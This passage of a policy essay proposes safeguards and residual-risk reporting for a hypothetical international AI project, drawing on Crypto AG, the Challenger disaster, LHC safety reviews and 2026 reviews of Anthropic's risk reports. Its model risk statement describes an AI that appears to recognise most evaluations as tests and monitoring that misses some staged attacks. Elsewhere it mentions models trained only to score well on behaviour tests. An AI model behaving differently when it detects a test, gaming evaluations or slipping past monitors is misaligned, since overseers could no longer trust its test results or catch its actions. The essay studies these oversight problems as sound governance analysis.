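The project should therefore guard the training process as closely as the finished weights. Staff from two different states should approve every change to the training data and code, and the inspectors should keep a complete record. Each sponsor's specialists should also be able to confirm that they are using the same file as everyone else by comparing digital fingerprints, short codes that change if anyone alters the file. This check would catch Crypto's trick of selling different versions to different customers, but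 not a single version that responds differently to different users, so evaluators should also compare the answers that users from each state receive.

### Flaws an agency would rather keep

An agency that learns of a flaw in widely used software can help fix it or use it for spying. America's National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly kept one flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for about five years. It warned Microsoft after its hacking tools had leaked, and Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used the flaw against computers that nobody had updated, and British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments.

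The United States has a committee of agencies that decides whether to tell software makers about flaws the government knows of. A document released in 2025 gave the first official count of these disclosures, 39 in the 2023 fiscal year, but left out how many flaws the government had kept secret. The companies' cryptography discoveries of December 2026 raise the same conflict on a larger scale, because the NSA both breaks codes and protects them.

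Agencies can reasonably argue that keeping some flaws secret lets them watch terrorists or hostile armies, but this depends on nobody else finding the flaws. A 2017 RAND study estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of a secret stock of flaws each year. At that rate, and if discoveries are independent, outsiders have a 44 per cent chance (1 − 0.943^10) of finding at least one of an agency's ten secret flaws within a year. If AI only doubled the rate, the chance would be 70 per cent.

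Agencies could keep secret the flaws they find by themselves, since no treaty on AI will stop them. But the 24-hour deadline for telling a software maker about a flaw the project's model has found should hold even if a sponsor's agency already knows of the flaw and is using it. A sponsor will sometimes lose a valuable source of intelligence this way. If the treaty allowed exceptions, however, each request for one would reveal which flaw an agency was using, and each exception would leave the other sponsors exposed to a weakness their own project had found.

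### Rules for liaison

Five rules would cover most dealings between the agencies and the project:

- Each sponsor declares up to two liaison officers to all the others. Anyone else on the staff who secretly works for an agency loses the job.
- The project logs every request from an agency and every answer. Inspectors and every sponsor's liaison officers can read the log.
- No agency may collect intelligence through the project's staff, equipment, model or customers. This includes reading the questions that customers ask, which would be as revealing as the messages sent on Crypto's machines.
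- Inspectors may examine any equipment an agency supplies and any use it makes of the model, with technicians from a different state.
- Each sponsor's responsible minister signs a yearly list of its agencies' dealings with the project.

None of these rules would have been sufficient in Iraq or Switzerland:

| Rule | UNSCOM | Crypto AG |
|---|---|---|
| Declared officers | Would have made any undeclared agent's presence a clear breach, but not revealed it | Little use, since the owners hid behind a foundation |
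| Logged requests | Would have recorded the agreed eavesdropping, but not the hidden antennas | Might have exposed the Swiss service's dealings with the Americans, if it had obeyed |
| Ban on collection | Would have barred the United States from keeping recordings unrelated to weapons | Would have removed the legal basis for the Swiss role, but not stopped the CIA |
| Inspection | The best chance of finding the antennas | Might have worked with access to the designs; examining one machine did not |
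| Minister's list | Would have forced someone in Washington to approve the operation or lie about it | Would have made it much harder to keep Swiss ministers ignorant for 26 years |

The rules work well against arrangements that people drift into, such as UNSCOM's growing dependence on American equipment, but much less well against an agency that sets out to deceive. The best hope of exposing such deception is an insider like Veerman or Crypto's head of research, who were both right but did not get a proper hearing. The right of staff to speak freely to the inspectors should cover suspicions that an agency is deceiving the project, and the inspectors should have to pass these on to all seven sponsors.

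The host could also silence insiders by law. In early 2025 the press revealed that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to customers' encrypted backups, under a law that forbids companies from disclosing such orders. The host's promise not to use its powers over contractors to gain access to the system should cover such secret orders, and anyone who receives one should be free to show it to the inspectors.

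Agencies will object that they can't work with a project that lets six other governments read its log. But the log need only record what the agencies ask of the project, not their informants' names. An agency that still finds this too open can guard the site's perimeter and vet its own country's staff, since neither job requires access to the model.

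## Reporting the risk that remains

Some danger will remain however well the sponsors inspect, test and guard the example project. Engineers call this the residual risk. The council needs an estimate of it before opening a hold point. Members of the public need one too, because they would suffer from a disaster without having had a vote.

### Why estimates come out too low

The people running and overseeing the project would tend to favor a low estimate of the residual risk. The director has promised a model by a certain date and needs the hold point to open. The engineers who built the safeguards find it hard to imagine how those safeguards could fail. Council delegates have approved the earlier stages, so a high estimate suggests that they made a mistake, and a minister who has told parliament that the project is safe won't want to correct the record. The seven sponsors would catch many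 of one another's errors in a dispute over money, because their interests conflict, but most of them would err in the same direction on residual risk.

An accident will seldom reveal that the director has understated the risk. If the true risk of a serious accident is 1 in 250 a year and the director reports 1 in 10,000, there is a 98 per cent chance (0.996^5) that five years will pass without one. Some people have the opposite incentive, to exaggerate the risk, but they rarely control the final text. A safety team may want a larger budget, and a sponsor that wants to slow the project may want to win votes.

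An honest statement of the remaining risk begins by describing the harm, because a 1 per cent risk means little until the reader knows what might happen, to whom and over what period. It gives a probability, or a range if the assessors can't defend a single figure, and the evidence for it. It lists how the analysis could be wrong, and records who disagrees and why. It also states what would change the estimate, so that readers can check later whether the assessors revised it as they said they would. Managers will be most tempted to cut the dissent, because a unanimous statement looks stronger.

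### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight ranged from roughly 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. He noted that at the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

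A safety officer at the launch range had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, about 1 in 25. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew. They said that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0", which described how safe the shuttle needed to be rather than how safe it was.

Feynman also asked three engineers and their manager to separately write down the chance that an engine failure would cut a flight short. The engineers wrote about 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it and, when Feynman pressed him, gave 1 in 100,000.

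NASA flew the shuttles 135 times and lost two. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 100, it would have been 39 per cent. The engineers' estimate was much closer, but even that may have been too low for the early flights. NASA later put the risk on those flights at about 1 in 10.

An estimate can shrink this far without anyone lying outright. If three levels of management each divide the figure by ten, perhaps because each trusts a safeguard that the level below has already counted, 1 in 100 becomes 1 in 100,000. A warning can also fail to reach the people who make the decision. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against flying in the cold. Their managers overruled them after NASA objected, and the officials who made the final decision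 never heard about the advice.

The example project's council should therefore receive estimates from the people closest to the model, written before those people confer. Managers could add their own figures and reasons but could not replace anyone else's.

### The safety of the Large Hadron Collider

In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared to start a collider called RHIC, some people asked whether its collisions might destroy the Earth. Critics later asked the same about CERN's more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). They feared that collisions could make a speck of "strange matter" that would convert every atomic nucleus it touched into more strange matter. They also feared that space itself might fall into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and leave the universe unfit for life. The fear that attracted most attention was that a tiny black hole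 would sink into the Earth and swallow it.

Physicists' main answer was that collisions like those in a collider already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars, some with far more energy than any collider can supply. CERN estimates that the Earth has already survived as many such collisions as about 100,000 complete LHC programmes would produce.

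In 2003, six physicists, most of them from outside CERN, wrote the laboratory's first review and found "no basis for any conceivable threat". On black holes, they relied on Stephen Hawking's theory that a black hole gives off radiation, which would make a microscopic one evaporate almost at once.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) traces how the safety argument about black holes changed. In 1999, physicists said that no collider could come near the energy needed to make one. In 2001, theorists suggested that the LHC might make them if space has hidden extra dimensions. The safety argument then depended on Hawking radiation, which nobody had observed, and some physicists hoped to use the collider to test whether it exists.

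The cosmic-ray argument had a gap too. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving at nearly the speed of light and would pass straight through the Earth. A head-on collision between two beams could make a black hole slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it.

CERN commissioned a second review, which Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, published three months before the collider started. Its treatment of black holes drew on a longer paper by Steven Giddings, of the University of California, and Michelangelo Mangano, of CERN. They argued in stages, so that each argument would still protect the Earth if the one before it failed:

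1. Several different physical theories predict that the black holes would evaporate.
2. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge. Matter would then slow down and trap even the fast ones made by cosmic rays, so the Earth's survival would show that they are harmless.
3. If they were both stable and neutral, many would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last anyway. Any that could do it quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop the fast ones. Astronomers can see that such stars have survived for far longer than that.

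Ellis and colleagues had new evidence about strange matter from RHIC, which had been running since 2000. Its measurements fitted simple models in which the LHC would be very unlikely to produce strange matter.

A five-member panel from CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, a body of outside scientists, checked and endorsed the review. The panel included the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft. Physics journals also published both papers.

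### The court cases and the critics

Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii in March 2008 to stop the collider. The judge dismissed the case that September for lack of jurisdiction, because the United States had paid too small a part of the cost for its environmental law to apply. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, ruling that the two had no standing to sue. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order in August 2008. Germany's constitutional court declined a similar complaint in 2010, on the grounds that a general distrust of physical laws was not enough to support it.

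Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, notes that none of the lawsuits over CERN's collider had led to a ruling on whether it was safe. CERN's immunity protected it from the courts of its host countries. A judge who heard such a case would also struggle to find a neutral expert, because nearly everyone who understands the physics either depends on it for a career or fears the disaster.

Johnson also criticised the 2008 group for its lack of independence. Four of its five members worked at CERN, and the fifth, Igor Tkachev, worked at a Russian institute. Mangano, a member of the group, co-wrote the paper on which its main argument about black holes depended. In 2000, the Italian physicist Francesco Calogero had complained that many colleagues responsible for such questions cared more about public relations than about complete objectivity.

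CERN replied that the 2003 group had been independent, that outside scientists had endorsed the 2008 review, and that the case for safety rested on observations of stars, which anyone could check. The last point is the strongest, because an author's bias doesn't affect whether white dwarfs survive, and no critic has shown a serious flaw in the staged argument. But the outside scientists reviewed a finished document for a laboratory they already advised, and none of them was assigned to try to prove that the collider was dangerous.

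The collider did have an accident, nine days after its first beam circulated in September 2008. A faulty electrical connection between two magnets led to a violent release of helium. Nobody was harmed, but repairs took more than a year. The managers of a new machine can be right that it poses no danger from black holes and still miss a faulty connection.

CERN could estimate the risk of its collider partly from cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions in nature. An AI project will have no such natural evidence, so its risk estimates will depend much more on the assessors' judgement, and their independence will matter more than it did at CERN. The sponsors' inspectorate should have its own assessors, pay a second group to argue that the model is dangerous, and publish both views.

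### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used the collider to make a more general point. An expert who calculates the chance of a disaster has really calculated the chance of a disaster if the argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A mean that the argument is sound. The full probability is then:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

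P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. In their example, a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. The report's argument looks solid, so a reader puts the chance that it is flawed at only 1 in 1,000, and the chance of the disaster if it is flawed at 1 in 1,000 too. The first term is 0.000000001 × 0.999, or just under one in a billion. The second is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

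The correction matters only for very small stated risks. If the stated risk had been 10 per cent, the same doubts would have changed it by about a hundredth of a percentage point. The correction matters most for claims like Mangano's, in a talk at Oxford, of probabilities below 10^-40, because nobody can be sure enough of an argument for such a number to describe the actual risk.

Researchers can roughly estimate the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 or 2 per cent of the time. An influential analysis of strange matter at RHIC, which put the risk below two in a billion a year, needed about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per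 cent, more than a million times the stated risk.

Physicists have made such mistakes when the stakes were high. In 1954 American weapon designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, P(X|not A), is much harder to know. A flaw can be a misprint, or an error that overstated the risk. RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in its safety argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument in 2005 and calculated a risk below one in a trillion a year, which was lower than the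 original figure, so the flaw had not hidden any danger. One case can't establish a rate, but it suggests that 1 in 1,000 may be too high for a collider.

Ord and colleagues also asked how low the figure would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. In 2008, the death of everyone on Earth would have meant 6.5 billion deaths. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, the second term of the formula had to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even with only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flawed argument, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought that nobody had justified a figure that low, though they did not claim that the collider was dangerous. They wanted people from outside physics to join a further study before CERN relied on its review.

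One objection to their reasoning is that it would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They answer that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to do that, so holding on to it is just as likely to end the world. Another objection is that their own paper might be wrong. They accept this, but calculate that a reader who thinks it 90 per cent likely to be wrong should still raise the one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in ten million.

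Their practical advice is more reliable than any of the numbers. A second argument reduces the risk a good deal if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses, which is why the three stages at CERN were more useful than a more precise estimate would have been. They also recommend that one team try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to demonstrate a danger, and that the two then criticise each other's work.

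For AI, both doubtful inputs are far larger. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but that training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. The table assumes that the example project's safety case puts the chance of a serious accident over six months at 1 in 10,000.

| View of the safety case | Chance that it is flawed | Chance of the accident if it is | Total risk |
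|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 5% | 0.5% | 0.03% (1 in 2,900) |
| Middle | 20% | 2% | 0.4% (1 in 250) |
| Unfavourable | 40% | 10% | 4% (1 in 25) |

All three totals are guesses, and the highest is more than 100 times the lowest, but they are still useful to a council. In the middle row, a tenfold improvement in the builder's own figure, to 1 in 100,000, would barely change the total. Adding a second, independent argument, also with a 20 per cent chance of being flawed, would cut the total to about 0.09 per cent. The council should therefore spend its money on the second argument.

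### Anthropic's August report

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the evaluator METR also read the private version, which was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall acceleration could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

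Both phrases describe 1.97 accurately, but only one would have worried readers. Two is also the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is met when progress runs, or the company expects it to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. A company just short of its threshold has a reason to describe itself as "below" it. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In the first week of November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated progress. Cotra concluded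 from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it.

METR based its finding on unusually good access. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Its staff did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

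Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) shows how much such an estimate depends on the method. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Scores on Anthropic's internal index had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff thought that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. An organisation free to choose its measure after seeing the results could have reported any of these figures, so the example project's treaty should fix the measure beforehand.

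METR published its estimated range for the acceleration, disclosed that the estimate was not unanimous, and gave reasons why the true figure might be higher or lower. Anthropic redacted important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the full report, notes that the redactions included the reasons for believing AI had caused most of the acceleration. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

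Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for keeping some safety information secret because it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic instead shows it to outside evaluators and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. That argument is a serious one for anyone who fears a race between laboratories. Secrecy also helps a company keep its lead, however, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

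METR has shown some independence under such terms. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, from February, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that the company could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. Yet METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. One member of the November team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company but declined it, and a colleague without the conflict checked the work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety.

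Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggests that Congress demand the full report. The sponsors of a joint project could arrange such access from the start. Each parliament would choose two members with security clearance to read the council's version of every risk statement. These members could not reveal any secrets in it, but they could tell the public whether the shorter version was a fair summary.

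### Wording that governments can accept

Seven governments may agree on the evidence but still disagree about how to describe it. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, avoids much of this disagreement by leaving the final text to its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and its writers. About 100 independent experts contribute, and some 30 governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts. The chair and writers make no policy recommendations, and they describe any disagreement among experts. The United States declined to back the second edition in February 2026 but could not prevent its publication.

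The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments much more control. Scientists write the long chapters, but government delegates must approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus. In Madrid in 1995, they argued at length over one adjective before accepting that the evidence suggested a "discernible" human influence on the climate. A government that has approved every line can't easily disown the summary. But approval takes days of negotiation, and any state can hold out for weaker wording.

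The example project needs Bengio's method because its council may have only days to decide, and because the IPCC's method would let the host veto any alarming sentence. Sponsors could attach signed comments of up to a page each.

The IPCC's likelihood scale is worth borrowing in part. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90 per cent, "likely" at least 66 per cent, and "unlikely" at most 33 per cent. Without such definitions, one delegate may take "unlikely" to mean 1 in 4 and another 1 in 1,000. But David Budescu and colleagues found that even when people had the definitions, they read the terms in sentences from IPCC reports as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended, and that printing the numbers beside the words helped.

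The bottom of the scale is also too coarse for rare disasters, as the table shows for an accident that would cost 20 billion euros.

| Probability | Strongest IPCC term that fits | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | Unlikely | €6.6 billion |
| 10% | Very unlikely | €2 billion |
| 1% | Exceptionally unlikely | €200 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | Exceptionally unlikely | €2 million |
| 1 in a million | Exceptionally unlikely | €20,000 |

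A council told only that harm is "exceptionally unlikely" could not tell whether to spend 100 million euros on another safeguard. The project should report the remaining risk in numbers, and add words only to help readers understand them.

The IPCC also rates its confidence in a finding separately, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. A separate rating works for sea-level rise, but it can mislead when the stated risk is tiny. If the assessors have low confidence in an argument that puts a disaster at one in a million, Ord and colleagues' formula implies that the real risk is probably much higher, so the assessors should include their doubts in the number itself.

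### A model statement

If the director of the example project asks to let its engineers use a new model as an agent with internet access for six months, the inspectorate's assessors write one statement for the council and a shorter one for the public. The public version may leave out names, secret sources and anything that would help an attacker, but it must give the same probability and range. The chief inspector signs both versions and publishes the number of passages removed.

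| Part | For the council | For the public |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | While working for the engineers, the model breaks into outside computers and causes deaths or at least €1 billion of damage. | The model could break into other people's computers and cause deaths or very costly damage. |
| Probability | About 1 in 250 over six months, with a range from 1 in 2,900 to 1 in 25. The builder's figure of 1 in 10,000 assumes that its safety case is sound. We put the chance that it is flawed at 5 to 40 per cent. | About 1 in 250 over six months. The risk could be as low as 1 in 2,900 or as high as 1 in 25. These figures are judgements and nobody can calculate them exactly. |
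| Evidence | No attempted break-in in 1,000 tests, but the model appeared to recognise 900 of them as tests. Monitoring software caught 57 of 60 staged attacks within a minute. The secret annex describes the three it missed. | The model passed all 1,000 tests, but seemed to know that 900 of them were tests. Monitoring software caught 57 of 60 practice attacks. |
| How this could be wrong | The other 100 tests rule out only failure rates above about 3 per cent. The monitoring software uses a model from the same family, which may have the same blind spots. Nobody has tested tasks that last more than a week. | The model may behave differently in real work, especially on long tasks that nobody has tested. The monitoring software may miss some attacks. |
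| Who disagrees | Two of the nine assessors would raise the top of the range to 1 in 10 because of the monitoring software. State C's institute agrees with them. The director believes the risk is about 1 in 2,000. | Two of the nine assessors think the risk could be as high as 1 in 10. The director thinks it is about 1 in 2,000. |
| What would change the estimate | One confirmed attempt to enter an outside system would raise it and end the permission at once. An independent second safety argument could lower it to about 1 in 1,100. Six months without an incident would lower it only slightly. | One real attempt to break into an outside system would raise the estimate and stop the work. A second safety argument that doesn't depend on the first could lower it. Six quiet months would not prove that the model is safe. |
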